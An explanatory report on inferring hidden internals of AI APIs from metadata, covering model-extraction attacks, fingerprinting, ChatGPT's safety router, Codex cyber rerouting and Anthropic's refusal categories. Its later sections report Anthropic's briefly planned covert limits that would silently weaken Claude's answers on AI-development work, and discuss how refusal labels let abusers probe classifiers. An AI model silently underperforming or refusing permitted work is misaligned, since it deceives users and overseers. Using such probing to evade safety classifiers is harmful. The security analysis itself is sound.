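# Inferring the hidden internals of AI systems from public API metadata

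## What an AI API returns and how outsiders reason from it

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their language models through an application programming interface, or API. A customer's program sends a request to the company's servers and receives a structured response. The model stays on those servers, so customers never receive its weights (the numbers set during training). Providers usually don't disclose the model's size, the instructions they add to requests, the filters around the model or the systems that run it.

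Along with the answer, each API response includes a model name, the amount of text processed, a status code and sometimes probabilities. The term API metadata covers everything an API returns or publishes besides the answer, including response time. An outsider can use this metadata to infer part of what the provider hides. Attackers do this, as do security researchers looking for weaknesses and customers checking that they get the model they pay for. Most of the reasoning comes from older work on web servers, operating systems and small machine-learning services.

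### The path of a request

Providers differ in which components they run and in what order, and they seldom publish the full design. In a typical request, the service first looks up the customer's key and compares recent use with the account's rate limit, the cap on how much it may send in a given time. A bad key or an exceeded limit ends the request with an error code before any model runs. A router then decides which of several models, or which group of machines, will answer. The provider may place a system prompt, instructions the customer does not see, before the customer's message. A safety classifier, a separate model, checks the request. The main model writes an answer, an output filter checks it, and a billing system charges for the text processed.

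Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* documents one of these stages in unusual detail. Safety classifiers on several Claude models can decline a request before any output or stop an answer partway. The customer then receives a successful response with the stop reason "refusal" and, in most cases, a category such as "cyber" or "bio". If the customer has switched on fallback, a second model takes over within the same call, and the response includes its name. For about an hour afterwards, the service may send later turns of that conversation straight to the second model. Anthropic charges for a "bio" refusal that comes before any output but not for a "cyber" one. Both count against the rate limit. A single decision by one hidden component can therefore show up in the stop reason, the model name, the token counts and the bill.

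### One response, field by field

The response below follows the format in OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, shortened and with made-up values. The request asked for a one-word greeting.

```
{
  "model": "example-large-2026-08",
  "choices": [{
    "message": {"content": "Hello"},
    "logprobs": {"content": [{
      "token": "Hello", "logprob": -0.349,
      "top_logprobs": [
        {"token": "Hello", "logprob": -0.349},
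        {"token": "Hi",    "logprob": -1.349}
      ]}]},
    "finish_reason": "stop"
  }],
  "usage": {"prompt_tokens": 14, "completion_tokens": 1},
  "service_tier": "default",
  "system_fingerprint": "fp_3c81a0"
}
```

| Field | Stage that produces it | Content |
|---|---|---|
| model | Router | Name of the model that answered, as the provider states it |
| content | Model, then output filter | The answer |
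| logprobs | Last step of the model | Logarithm of the probability of the chosen token and its nearest rivals |
| finish_reason | Model or output filter | "stop" for a natural end, "length" for a size limit, "content_filter" for a filter's intervention |
| usage | Tokenizer and billing | Tokens in the prompt and in the answer |
| service_tier | Router | Processing class that the service used |
| system_fingerprint | Serving machinery | Code for the backend configuration |

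A caller cannot count on getting all of these. OpenAI returns logprobs only on request, for at most 20 candidate tokens per position, and says that support for settings differs between models. Its sample response, for a model called gpt-6.2-astra, has an empty logprobs field and no backend identifier. OpenAI's field reference, *Chat*, lists that identifier as deprecated, meaning that developers should stop relying on it. Vincent Schmalbach's *What Is a System Fingerprint in LLM APIs?* explains that when the identifier does appear, a new value shows that the provider is reporting a different configuration, but not whether the hardware, software or model changed.

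Two stages of the path have no field of their own. The account check shows up only in error codes, and a hidden system prompt shows up, if at all, as a prompt token count too high for the customer's text alone.

### Tokens, logits and the two stages of inference

Before a model can process text, a fixed procedure called the tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are often words or parts of words. Each model family has its own tokenizer and its own list of possible tokens, commonly tens or hundreds of thousands of them. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a raw score for every entry on the list. These scores are the logits. The softmax formula converts them into probabilities:

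p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Here z_i is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole list. Suppose the list held only "Hello", "Hi" and "Hey", with logits of 4, 3 and 1. The exponentials are about 54.6, 20.1 and 2.7, which add up to 77.4, so the probabilities are 70.5%, 25.9% and 3.5%. The natural logarithm of the first probability is −0.349, the value in the sample response.

Taking logarithms on both sides gives ln p_i = z_i − ln Σ_j exp(z_j). The last term is the same for every token, so logprobs are the logits shifted by the same amount. A caller who sees logprobs of −0.349 and −1.349 can tell that the two logits differ by 1, but not that they were 4 and 3. The model then draws a token at random according to the probabilities. The temperature setting first divides all logits by a chosen number, which makes the draw more or less predictable. Another setting, logit bias, lets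 the caller add a number between −100 and 100 to the logits of chosen tokens, so an outsider can change the hidden scores by a known amount and see how the output changes.

Running a trained model, which engineers call inference, happens in two stages. In the first, the model processes the whole prompt, largely in parallel, and stores intermediate results for reuse. In the second it writes the answer one token at a time, and each new token requires another pass through the model. Total response time is then roughly

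T ≈ T_first + (n − 1) · t

where T_first is the time to first token, n the number of tokens in the answer and t the time per further token. With half a second for the first and 20 milliseconds for each of the rest, an answer of 200 tokens takes about 4.5 seconds. A longer prompt raises T_first. A larger model tends to raise both terms, although faster hardware can hide the difference. Some models also write reasoning tokens that the customer never sees, which OpenAI counts separately under usage, and in that case the first visible token may come long after the first one the model wrote.

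### Inferring structure from outside

The simplest method in security testing is banner grabbing, which means reading the description a server gives of its own software. A web server sends header lines with each response, and one of them, Server, often contains a product and version such as "Apache/2.4.41 (Unix)". Y-Security's *Fingerprint Web Server* (2021) explains that testers look for the version because old ones may have known flaws. Administrators can change or delete the Server header, and OWASP's *Fingerprint Web Server (OTG-INFO-002)*, an older guide from a software security non-profit, includes an example that reads only "Unknown-Webserver/1.0".

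Where the label is missing or doubtful, testers use fingerprinting, which identifies a system by comparing its observable traits with those of known systems. In an example from the same guide, four server products received a request for version 3.0 of HTTP, the web's protocol, which did not exist at the time. Apache and SunONE returned error 400, Netscape's server returned error 505, and Microsoft's returned the page normally.

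The network scanner Nmap does this with operating systems. *Remote OS detection via TCP/IP Stack FingerPrinting* (Fyodor, 1998) describes the approach and its implementation. Nmap now sends up to 16 probes that exploit ambiguities in the internet standards, where programmers of different systems had to make their own choices. One probe is a packet with no flags set. Another combines the flag that opens a connection with the flag that closes it. Nmap records dozens of attributes of the replies, including the order of optional fields and the size of the receive window, which has more than 80 known values. It then compares the result with a database of over 2,600 known fingerprints, according to Nmap's *OS Detection*. A firewall that drops a probe can spoil the match, because the missing reply then looks like a trait of the operating system.

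A side channel is an unintended signal that depends on something the designers meant to hide. The textbook case is a login program that compares a guess with the stored password letter by letter and stops at the first mismatch. Every wrong guess produces the same error message, but a guess with three correct letters takes slightly longer than a guess with none. An attacker who can measure the difference finds a password of eight lowercase letters in at most 208 distinct guesses, eight rounds of 26, where blind search might need 209 billion. With an AI API, the caller's own response times can play this part. (Listening in on other people's encrypted connections is a different activity with different evidence.)

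The closest ancestor of work on AI APIs is the extraction of small machine-learning models. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, studied cloud services that returned a confidence value with each prediction. Their simplest target was logistic regression, which computes the probability of a "yes" from an input x with d features as

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + β)))

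The d weights in w and the constant β are secret. Inverting the formula gives w·x + β = ln(p / (1 − p)), so each query gives one linear equation in the unknowns, and d + 1 independent queries are enough to solve for them all. With one feature, that takes two queries. If x = 0 returns 0.731, then β is 1. If x = 1 returns 0.953, then w + β is 3, so w is 2.

Tramèr and colleagues recovered every such model they tried, using 41 queries on average and never more than 113. On Amazon's service, they copied a digit classifier they had trained in their own account, using 650 queries in 70 seconds. Copying a small neural network with 2,225 unknowns took 11,125 queries, and the copy agreed with the original on over 99.9% of inputs. Decision trees can't be recovered by solving equations, because their confidence values jump from one branch to the next, so the researchers used those values to identify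 the branches and trace the tree. Leaving out confidence values meant that an attack needed up to a hundred times as many queries, but did not prevent it.

*I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022) explains that the equation method requires the attacker to know the model's architecture, because the architecture determines the form of the equations. *An Overview of Privacy in Machine Learning* (2020) lists attacks that extract the architecture itself or the settings used in training. Nobody can solve for the billions of weights in a modern language model this way, but its last step is still a softmax, and every logprob it returns gives an equation involving the model's internal values.

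### Ruling out candidates

Fingerprinting, timing attacks and extraction all use the same procedure. An investigator lists the internals the system might have and works out what an outsider would observe in each case. The investigator then sends a query for which those predictions differ and rules out the candidates that the response contradicts. Most of the skill is in choosing the query, because one for which all candidates predict the same response can't rule any of them out, even if it is repeated many times.

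In an example using an ordinary web server, Kar, Natadze and colleagues (2022), in *HTTPFuzz*, ran nginx and changed its Server header to read "Apache/2.4.52", a rival product. An outsider who encounters this server has at least three possibilities to consider. It may be a plain Apache server, nginx with a false header, or two machines, with nginx as a proxy that relays requests to Apache and passes Apache's header back.

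| Candidate | Ordinary request | Malformed request | Request that nginx forwards and Apache rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apache alone | Apache header | Apache error page | Apache error page |
| nginx with a false header | Apache header | nginx error page | No Apache error page |
| nginx in front of Apache | Apache header | nginx error page | Apache error page |

The header text can't distinguish the three candidates because all of them would produce the same text. A malformed request is more informative, such as the one Y-Security sends with "SANTA CLAUS" in place of the protocol name. Apache's default error page includes a sentence about a request the server could not understand, while nginx's shows a centred heading above a line, with the product's name and version. Getting the nginx page back rules out Apache alone, provided nobody has replaced the default pages. The order of the header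 lines can support the same conclusion, since Apache puts the date before the server name and nginx puts it after, but this evidence is weaker because several products share an order.

That leaves two candidates, and the proxy is a plausible one. In *Untangle*, Topcuoglu, Onarlioglu and colleagues (2024) cite a June 2023 count in which 64% of the 10,000 most popular sites sat behind a content delivery network, a layer of relay servers. To tell layers apart, they sent about 4.3 million odd requests to 13 server products and recorded which ones each product rejected and which it forwarded unchanged. They found 125,629 requests that nginx forwarded and Apache rejected. Any of these can settle the question if the machines run versions that behave like the ones tested, because an Apache error page would then mean that an Apache server stands behind the nginx proxy.

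Topcuoglu and colleagues automated the choice of requests and tested it on stacks of three servers. In 756 experiments, their tool identified every server in the first layer, 90.3% in the second and 50.7% in the third. This drop matters for AI services because a router, a classifier and a filter may all sit between the caller and the model. Poorly chosen queries fail much sooner. Kar and colleagues ran eight existing fingerprinting tools against servers with altered or missing headers, and most failed. Elimination also assumes that the true answer is on the list of candidates, so a careful tool keeps "unknown" as a possible result.

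### Declared and measured signals

The false Server header is a declared signal, a value the provider states. Model names and token counts are also declared signals. A measured signal is one the caller observes, such as response time or how the API responds to a malformed request.

Declared signals are precise and easy to collect, but the caller sees only what the provider chose to report. A value can be false, outdated or a placeholder. For example, OpenAI returns a logprob of −9999.0 for a token outside the 20 most likely. That value marks the token as "very unlikely" and would distort any calculation that treated it as a real log probability.

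Measured signals, such as response time, are harder to fake but much messier. Response time depends on the model, the network, how many other customers are waiting, and whether the service has kept the prompt's intermediate results from an earlier request. Averaging repeated measurements reduces random error. If single measurements scatter by 200 milliseconds, the average of 100 independent ones scatters by about 20, because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of measurements. Averaging doesn't remove a steady bias, such as the delay from a slow connection or an extra component on the path. For example, Anthropic notes that when a classifier declines a streamed request before any output and a second model takes over, the wait for the first byte includes the declined attempt. A caller who looked only at response time might conclude that the answering model was slow, but the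 usage record in the same response lists both attempts.

A caller can sometimes test a declared signal by measurement. The logprob of −0.349 in the sample response implies that "Hello" should come up in 70.5% of runs at a temperature of 1, or about 705 times in 1,000 identical requests, give or take 14 or so. A count of 600 would show that the stated probability does not describe the process that produced the text. Another model may have answered, or the service may have applied a sampling setting or filter that it did not report.

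## Names, identifiers and status fields that disclose components

Engineers name the models, routers and filters they build, and those names sometimes appear in the data customers receive. Between September 2025 and March 2026, users found text fields that pointed to a model's undisclosed origin, a safety router, a substitute model and the search step inside ChatGPT. Anthropic documents its safety classifiers' decisions in a separate field. The companies confirmed most of these components, but several users inferred more than the fields showed.

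### Why internal names reach users

Internal model names can reach customers partly because companies share serving software. A company that rents computing from a hosting provider usually requests a model by the name under which the host stores it. Many hosts copy the format of OpenAI's API, in which every request and response contains a model name. A company that sells the model under its own brand must therefore replace the public name with the host's name before the request reaches the host. The customer can read the internal name if the application on their computer makes this replacement, or if the company doesn't restore the public name in the response.

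Engineers also add fields for debugging. Attaching the names of the router and model, along with the settings, to a response is a simple way to record what produced it, which helps when a user complains about an odd answer. The application doesn't display these fields, so they can easily stay in the released product.

The API must include other fields because the customer's program uses them. When Anthropic's API falls back to a second model, the answer contains a marker where that model took over. The program must send the marker back in the same place on the next turn, because the API uses its position to check the surrounding blocks of model reasoning. The usage record names the model behind each attempt, because Anthropic charges at that model's rates and customers need the names to check the bill.

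Users can read these fields in their own traffic with ordinary tools. A web browser's developer panel lists the requests a page sends and the responses it gets, and many command-line programs can log the same data. For a desktop application, a user can run a debugging proxy, a program on the same computer that relays and displays the application's traffic.

### What each field can show

| Field | What it can show | What it leaves open |
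|---|---|---|
| Model name | Which model the service reports, often with a version date | Whether the report is true, and what the developer built the model from |
| Model list | Models that the account may request | Models that only the provider can call |
| Backend fingerprint | A change in the reported configuration between two requests | What changed |
| Response headers | A request number, the remaining rate limit, sometimes a relay server on the path | Components that add no header, or whose headers a relay removes |
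| Stop reason | Whether the model finished, reached a size limit or met a filter | Which words set off the filter |
| Error code | Which check rejected the request | How close other requests came to rejection |

The model name is the most informative of these fields, but a provider can put any text in it, and some resellers return the name of a better model than the one they run.

A model list is useful mainly for comparison with responses, because a name that appears in responses but on no list points to a component that customers can't choose. Anthropic's list also shows which models may replace each model after a refusal. *Fallbacks*, a manual page for the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, gives Claude Opus 4.8 as the only permitted substitute for Claude Fable 5. Customers can also let Anthropic choose the substitute, in which case the choice depends on the category of the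 refusal. Anthropic's list doesn't include those assignments, so customers have to read the substitute's name from the response.

The backend fingerprint, which OpenAI calls system_fingerprint, is useful only when its values are compared over time. Suppose a developer sends the same request every day at a temperature of 0, the setting with the least randomness. For two weeks the answer and the fingerprint stay the same, and then both change on the same day. A change on OpenAI's side is a more likely explanation than a fault in the developer's program. If the answer had changed but the fingerprint had not, the cause would remain open. If the fingerprint alternated between two values within an hour, the service would more likely be running two configurations side by side than undergoing an upgrade.

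### Cursor's Composer 2

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, released a model called Composer 2 on 19 March 2026. In the launch post, Cursor credited the model's quality to its "first continued pretraining run", meaning further training of an existing model on a large body of text. Cursor did not say which existing model it had used.

On the same day a developer who goes by the name of Fynn posted this identifier on X:

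```
accounts/anysphere/models/kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast
```

According to the post reproduced in King of Computer Media's *Embarrassing! Cursor's self-developed programming model Composer 2 was caught* (2026), Fynn had been "messing with the OpenAI base URL in Cursor". The base URL is the address where the editor sends its requests.

Accounts differ on where the identifier appeared. VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* reports that Fynn ran a debugging proxy and found it in an outgoing request, whereas Heloir Yan's *What Cursor Didn't Say About Composer 2* (2026) places it in the API's response. Fynn's wording fits the first account better, because the editor sends its requests to the user's own machine when the user enters that machine's address. The difference has some weight as evidence, because a name in a request shows which model the editor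 requested, and the service could in principle have used another one. Fynn also noted that Composer 1.5, the previous model, had blocked this kind of interception. Cursor soon blocked it for Composer 2 as well.

The identifier has six parts, and outsiders could read some of them with much more confidence than others.

| Part | Likely reading | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| accounts/anysphere/models | A model stored under the account of Anysphere, the company behind Cursor | Fits the later statement that Cursor used the hosting company Fireworks AI |
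| kimi-k2p5 | Kimi K2.5, with "p" for the decimal point | Cursor and the makers of Kimi confirmed it |
| rl | Reinforcement learning, which is training by reward | Cursor confirmed this training stage |
| 0317 | 17 March | Guess |
| s515 | Training step 515 | Guess |
| fast | A version that Cursor serves at higher speed | Probable, since Cursor offers a "fast variant" |

*The Base Model Controversy Behind Composer 2* (2026) says only that these parts resemble a date and a training step. Even if 0317 is a date, it could be the day a training run started, the day it ended or the day someone copied the file.

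A label can also survive from an earlier experiment, so the name by itself did not prove that Kimi K2.5 was inside the finished product. Yulun Du leads pretraining at Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes Kimi. King of Computer Media reports that Du's team tested Composer 2's tokenizer and found it identical to Kimi's. Du later deleted the posts about the test. The tokenizer test doesn't depend on the label, so the two findings together were stronger evidence than either alone. Some doubt remained, because another Kimi model with the same tokenizer would also have passed, and a company can adopt a tokenizer without the model.

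Cursor confirmed this within a day. Lee Robinson, its vice president of developer education, first said that Composer 2 had started from an open-source base and then named Kimi K2.5. Aman Sanger, a co-founder, called the omission "a miss", as eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* reports. On 20 March the official Kimi account congratulated Cursor and wrote that Kimi K2.5 provided the foundation. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes the statement in full. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives the most detailed confirmation. The team chose Kimi K2.5 after comparing base models on coding knowledge, prediction of Cursor's own code and ability to keep track of a program's state. The model has 1.04 trillion parameters, with 32 billion active for each token.

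Fynn's comment that Composer 2 was "just Kimi K2.5 with RL" went beyond the evidence. The identifier contains a tag for reinforcement learning and none for continued pretraining, but an identifier need not list every training stage. The Cursor Research Team describe a long run of further training before the reinforcement learning began. Most of it used sequences of 32,000 tokens, followed by a shorter phase with sequences of up to 256,000 tokens and a brief one on selected coding tasks. Robinson estimated that the Kimi base accounted for about a quarter of the total compute. On Cursor's own benchmark, Composer 2 scored 61.3 and Composer 1.5 scored 44.2. *The Base Model Controversy Behind Composer 2* attributes the gain largely to the extra pretraining, although Cursor had published no experiment that separated the effects of the two stages.

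The accusation that Cursor had used Kimi without permission also went beyond what a name could show. Du asked publicly why Cursor was not respecting the licence or paying a fee. The licence requires products with more than 20 million dollars in monthly revenue to display the name "Kimi K2.5" prominently. Cursor's estimated revenue was about 2 billion dollars a year, or roughly 167 million a month, and its interface displayed no such name. The Kimi account then wrote that Cursor had access through Fireworks AI under an "authorized commercial partnership". Neither company has published the terms, so outsiders can't tell whether the agreement replaced the requirement to display the name. Cursor has since stated on its site that the next version, Composer 2.5, starts from the same Kimi model.

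### ChatGPT's safety router

The ChatGPT website receives structured data from OpenAI's servers much as a customer's program does. On 27 September 2025 a user on X reported that this data showed messages going to a model that the user had not selected. A day later, Lex (2025), in *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, published an analysis of 48 interactions, together with the raw records. Three fields carried the argument:

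- is_autoswitcher_enabled had the value "true".
- auto_switcher_race_winner had the value "autoswitcher".
- model_slug, the short internal name of the answering model, had the value "gpt-5-chat-safety".

An outsider can infer from these fields that a component called the autoswitcher was active, that it prevailed over some alternative, and that a model with "safety" in its name wrote the answer. The word "race" might mean that several components run at once and the first to respond determines the result, or it might be left over from an older design.

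Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied for OpenAI on 28 September that the company had begun testing a safety routing system (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). When a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics", the system might switch to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 designed for such cases. It decided message by message, the switch was temporary, and ChatGPT would name the active model if a user asked. Turley confirmed the router and the switch, but he did not mention the name gpt-5-chat-safety or give the rule that triggers a switch.

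Lex claimed to have found that rule, writing that "any prompt containing emotional or persona-based context" set off the router. The sample can't support this claim, because Lex selected only interactions that had gone to the safety model before sorting their prompts by intent with the help of another language model. Even if all of those prompts were emotional, the router might have let other emotional prompts through, and the sample would not include them.

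In the most interesting pair of similar requests, "Distil that last reply for me" went to the ordinary model, while "That's amazing, Nexus. Distil it now for me" went to the safety model (Nexus was the user's name for the chatbot). Lex treated this as proof that personal framing triggers the router. But the second prompt adds both praise and a name, and the two prompts came at different points in a conversation. The router may also take earlier messages into account. A proper test would repeat both prompts many times in fresh conversations, preferably from several accounts, and change one feature at a time.

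Sample size is also a problem. Even if all 48 prompts had been emotional and all had gone to the safety model, a router that failed to send 6% of emotional prompts there would produce that result about one time in twenty (0.94^48 ≈ 0.05). This calculation assumes 48 independent trials, but messages from one user's conversations are not independent.

Lex had stronger evidence for the claim that the router acted more broadly than OpenAI had first indicated. A company blog post of 2 September had described the routing as a measure for "acute distress", and a cheerful request for a summary does not easily fit that description. "Previously undisclosed" was only partly right, because OpenAI had announced a routing system in that post weeks earlier but had not told users when their own messages were affected.

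The Decoder also mentions reports of a second hidden model, gpt-5-a-t-mini, which seemed to answer prompts that might be asking for something illegal. The name shows that a model with that label exists, but observers can only guess its purpose from the prompts that reached it, and nobody outside OpenAI has established what "a-t" stands for.

### GPT-5.3-Codex requests answered by GPT-5.2

In February 2026 a similar switch appeared in Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant. A customer described it on the forum Hacker News in *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026). The customer had been using GPT-5.3-Codex since the morning of 12 February. In the afternoon the responses became much slower and felt different, so the customer turned on detailed logging. The log entry for a response completed at 20:41 UTC lists the model as "gpt-5.2-2025-12-11".

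The customer's impression of speed would have been a poor guide to which model was running. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, another user found the new model about three times slower than GPT-5.2-Codex, a close relative of the substitute. By that standard, a switch to the older model should have felt faster. The model field identified the substitute, if one accepts OpenAI's own label.

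OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains the cause. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model the company treated as highly capable in cybersecurity. Automated classifiers look for suspicious activity and send high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which is less capable in cybersecurity. OpenAI adds that the name of the responding model will appear in API request logs, so a customer would expect to see this log entry after a switch.

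The word "silently" in the customer's title fairly described the customer's experience of the product. At the time of OpenAI's notice, only an early test version of the Codex command-line program displayed a message about rerouting, and other versions were to follow within days. But OpenAI had not concealed the substitute's name.

It is harder to say whether the classifier flagged this customer by mistake. OpenAI acknowledges that legitimate work, including work unrelated to security, may occasionally trigger the system, and it offers identity verification as a way to regain access. The customer later reported that the rerouting had returned despite verification, which suggests a fault. It could have been a software bug, a delay in recognising the verification or an overly sensitive classifier, all of which would leave the same model name in the log. A participant on the developer forum also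 complained of false triggers and suspected that OpenAI was secretly comparing different Codex models on its users. The documented safety switch explains the observations without any such experiment.

Rerouting is weak evidence about the content of the rerouted request. In February, OpenAI applied many of these checks to whole accounts and planned to move to individual requests later, so a harmless question could go to GPT-5.2 because of something the customer had asked the day before. According to Turley, ChatGPT's safety router decided message by message, so the model name was better evidence about the message itself. Someone who compares prompts to find out what triggers a switch first needs to know whether the check applies to whole accounts or individual requests.

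The same monitoring could also produce an error. Participants in *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* quote OpenAI as saying that it may temporarily withdraw access if suspicious traffic exceeds certain thresholds. API requests then fail with the error code "cyber_policy". The code discloses that a policy check exists and what its subject is, but not the thresholds.

### ChatGPT's search queries

When ChatGPT searches the web, it usually breaks the user's question into several narrower queries, sometimes three and sometimes a dozen. Marketing specialists call this query fan-out. For a time, the data sent to the website listed those queries in a field called search_model_queries, which anyone could read in the browser's developer panel. Search Engine Journal's *The Shortcut Behind Some AI Optimization Tools* describes browser extensions and paid services that used the field to show companies what ChatGPT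 searched for when someone asked about their brand.

The field contained the intermediate output of a step that the user never saw, so it disclosed more than a component's name. An outsider could infer from it that a model rewrites the question before any search. OpenAI's servers sent the queries in plain text, so security researchers would call the field a declared signal rather than "a side-channel observation technique", the article's term. The article's comparison with reading someone else's mail doesn't fit either, since the users were looking at data that their own browsers had received. Its better argument is that OpenAI had never documented the field and had no obligation to keep it.

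The field disappeared in early March 2026. OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant to all ChatGPT users on 3 March, and on 7 March the German publication SEO Südwest reported that the queries were no longer visible, which two researchers, Chris Long and Jérôme Salomon, had noticed independently. The timing suggests that the new release caused this, but Search Engine Journal rightly leaves open whether OpenAI removed the field on purpose or lost it in a redesign. The disappearance is not evidence that ChatGPT stopped splitting questions, because a service can keep a component and stop reporting it.

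OpenAI doesn't appear to have confirmed what the field contained, which makes this case weaker than the others, although the queries were specific enough that few people doubted them. The tools' sales pitch is more doubtful, because a list of queries from one conversation shows only what ChatGPT searched for on that occasion. Another user with a different history, or the same user an hour later, might have gotten a different list, because a model that picks its words at random can phrase its queries differently each time. The queries also didn't show which search results the model used. To learn how ChatGPT treats its brand, a company would have needed many runs and a record of the sources in the final answers.

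### Refusal categories in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic puts some of this information into its API on purpose. For Claude Fable 5 and several later models, Anthropic documents five refusal categories:

- "cyber" covers help with malware or the exploitation of software flaws.
- "bio" covers dangerous laboratory methods.
- "frontier_llm" covers help with the development of competing AI models.
- "reasoning_extraction" covers attempts to make the model write out its internal reasoning.
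- "general_harms" covers other breaches of the usage policy.

The category can also be empty, which Anthropic describes as a normal, permanent value. A customer who sees "cyber" can conclude that a classifier stopped the request under the cybersecurity policy. The label doesn't show how many classifiers there are, because the five categories could come from five separate models or from a single model with five outputs.

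Sources disagree about whether a response from a fallback model includes the category of the original refusal. In Anthropic's documentation, the marker that records the switch to a second model includes the category, and a sample response gives it as "cyber". UK AISI writes that the category is not included. Anthropic's page is the first-hand source and has a worked example, so UK AISI's description probably reflects an earlier version of the API. A category missing from old logs may therefore be due to the format.

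For a short time, one group of interventions gave no signal. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a 319-page system card, a document on the model's safety. In a post the next day, Willison (2026) quotes the passage that caused an outcry. Anthropic had added measures that would limit Claude's effectiveness on requests aimed at developing advanced language models, such as work on training infrastructure or specialised chips. These safeguards would "not be visible to the user", and the requests would not be passed to another model. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports the company's estimate that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

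Not all of Fable 5's safeguards were hidden, though accounts of this episode sometimes suggest they were. From the start, the restrictions on cybersecurity and biology, which users met most often, sent them to a weaker model with a visible notice. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes early data from Anthropic in which more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback.

Anthropic reversed the policy almost immediately. It told Fortune on 10 June that it would make the safeguards visible, and *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the details that followed on 11 June. Flagged requests would visibly fall back to Claude Opus 4.8 "starting this week", and the API would return a reason for each refusal. Because the change arrived in stages, the 11 June announcement doesn't cleanly separate data collected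 before and after it. The current documentation includes a "frontier_llm" category for these refusals.

The public learned of the hidden safeguards from the system card, and no one had found them through metadata. At the time, a response with an ordinary stop reason and the expected model name could still contain a deliberately weakened answer. An outsider could have detected this only by comparing the quality of many answers. Because the safeguards affected three requests in 10,000, even a large random sample of everyday traffic would have contained very few weakened answers. A normal status field is therefore weak evidence that no filter acted.

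### Honest users and abusers

Labels such as these help honest users mainly in deciding what to do next. A security engineer whose legitimate request gets a "cyber" refusal can send it to another model. For "reasoning_extraction", Anthropic recommends no substitute model and advises customers to change the prompt. The offending instruction may be in a tool description the customer forgot about. Without the category, both customers would have to guess why their requests were refused.

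People who test models depend on the labels even more. UK AISI warns that a refused task typically scores zero, the same as a failed one. A laboratory that overlooked the refusals would underestimate what the model can do. If it had switched on fallback and missed the handoffs, its score for Fable 5 would partly reflect answers from Claude Opus 4.8. UK AISI's software therefore records each handoff and can stop a test when a model refuses.

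A label also helps abusers, because it immediately shows them which policy a request triggered and lets them test whether rewording the request changes the result. Anthropic gave this as its reason for hiding the safeguards on AI development. It wrote that visible safeguards "can be probed" and so have to be robust, which takes time. Hidden ones could be narrower and cause fewer false alarms, and the company could release the model sooner. These are real advantages, and Anthropic's later apology did not dispute them.

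Coarse labels still seem better on balance. An abuser whose request fails can usually tell from the missing answer, and one who gets a substitute model can often tell from its name. The abuser learns more from the category, but removing it would mostly slow probing, much as leaving out confidence values slowed the model-copying attacks of Tramèr and colleagues without stopping them. Honest users are less able to recover the missing information, because few of them will run hundreds of tests to find out why one request failed. Silently weakening the model is a stronger defence than omitting the label, because the abuser doesn't even see a refusal. But it also leaves every customer in the affected field unsure whether a poor answer is the best the model can do. According to Goldman, Nathan Lambert, a researcher on open models, called losing access this way "appalling".

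Anthropic's current design limits the feedback in other ways. The response contains a category but no score, so it doesn't show how close a request came to passing. Anthropic charges for "frontier_llm" and "reasoning_extraction" refusals as well as "bio" ones. It does this to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around the safeguards, and it chose categories in which it measures few false alarms. "Cyber" refusals are free, which spares security professionals from paying for the classifier's mistakes but also makes probing in that category cheaper.

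## Token counts, tokenizers and hidden text

Providers declare token counts for billing, but a customer can also use them as measurements. The customer controls every character of their own prompt and can edit one part to see how much the count changes. The count depends on things the provider hides, such as the tokenizer, any text it added to the prompt, and the reasoning that came before the visible answer.

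### Identifying a tokenizer

A word that is a single token for one model family may take several for another. *Identifying Pony Alpha* (davedean, 2026) illustrates this with two imaginary tokenizers. One has a token for "elephant", and the other cuts the word into "ele", "p", "h" and "ant". A developer sends "Hello" and gets a prompt count of 2,014, most of which comes from instructions the developer can't see. Sending "Hello elephant" then gives 2,018. The extra word takes four tokens, so the model uses the second tokenizer. The hidden instructions are the same in both requests, so they don't affect the difference.

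Pony Alpha was a model that appeared in early February 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace that offers many companies' models through one API. The listing didn't name the maker. davedean sent the model 17 test strings and compared the counts with those of four published tokenizers, which anyone can run on their own computer. Seven of the strings gave these results:

| Test string | Pony Alpha | GLM-4 | Qwen 2.5 | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3 |
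|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hello, world! | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 123456789012345 | 9 | 9 | 15 | 5 | 5 |
| Привет мир ("Hello world" in Russian) | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Eight Chinese characters | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Two control markers from GLM's format | 2 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| A control marker from Qwen's format, then "system" | 7 | 7 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama, horse and unicorn emoji | 7 | 9 | 3 | 8 | 9 |

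The tokenizer of GLM-4, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, matched on 16 of the 17 strings. Qwen's matched on 11, and DeepSeek's and Llama's on ten each. These totals make the results look closer than they are, because six of the strings have the same count under all four tokenizers and so can't distinguish between them. On the other 11 strings, GLM-4 matched ten times, Qwen five, and DeepSeek and Llama four each.

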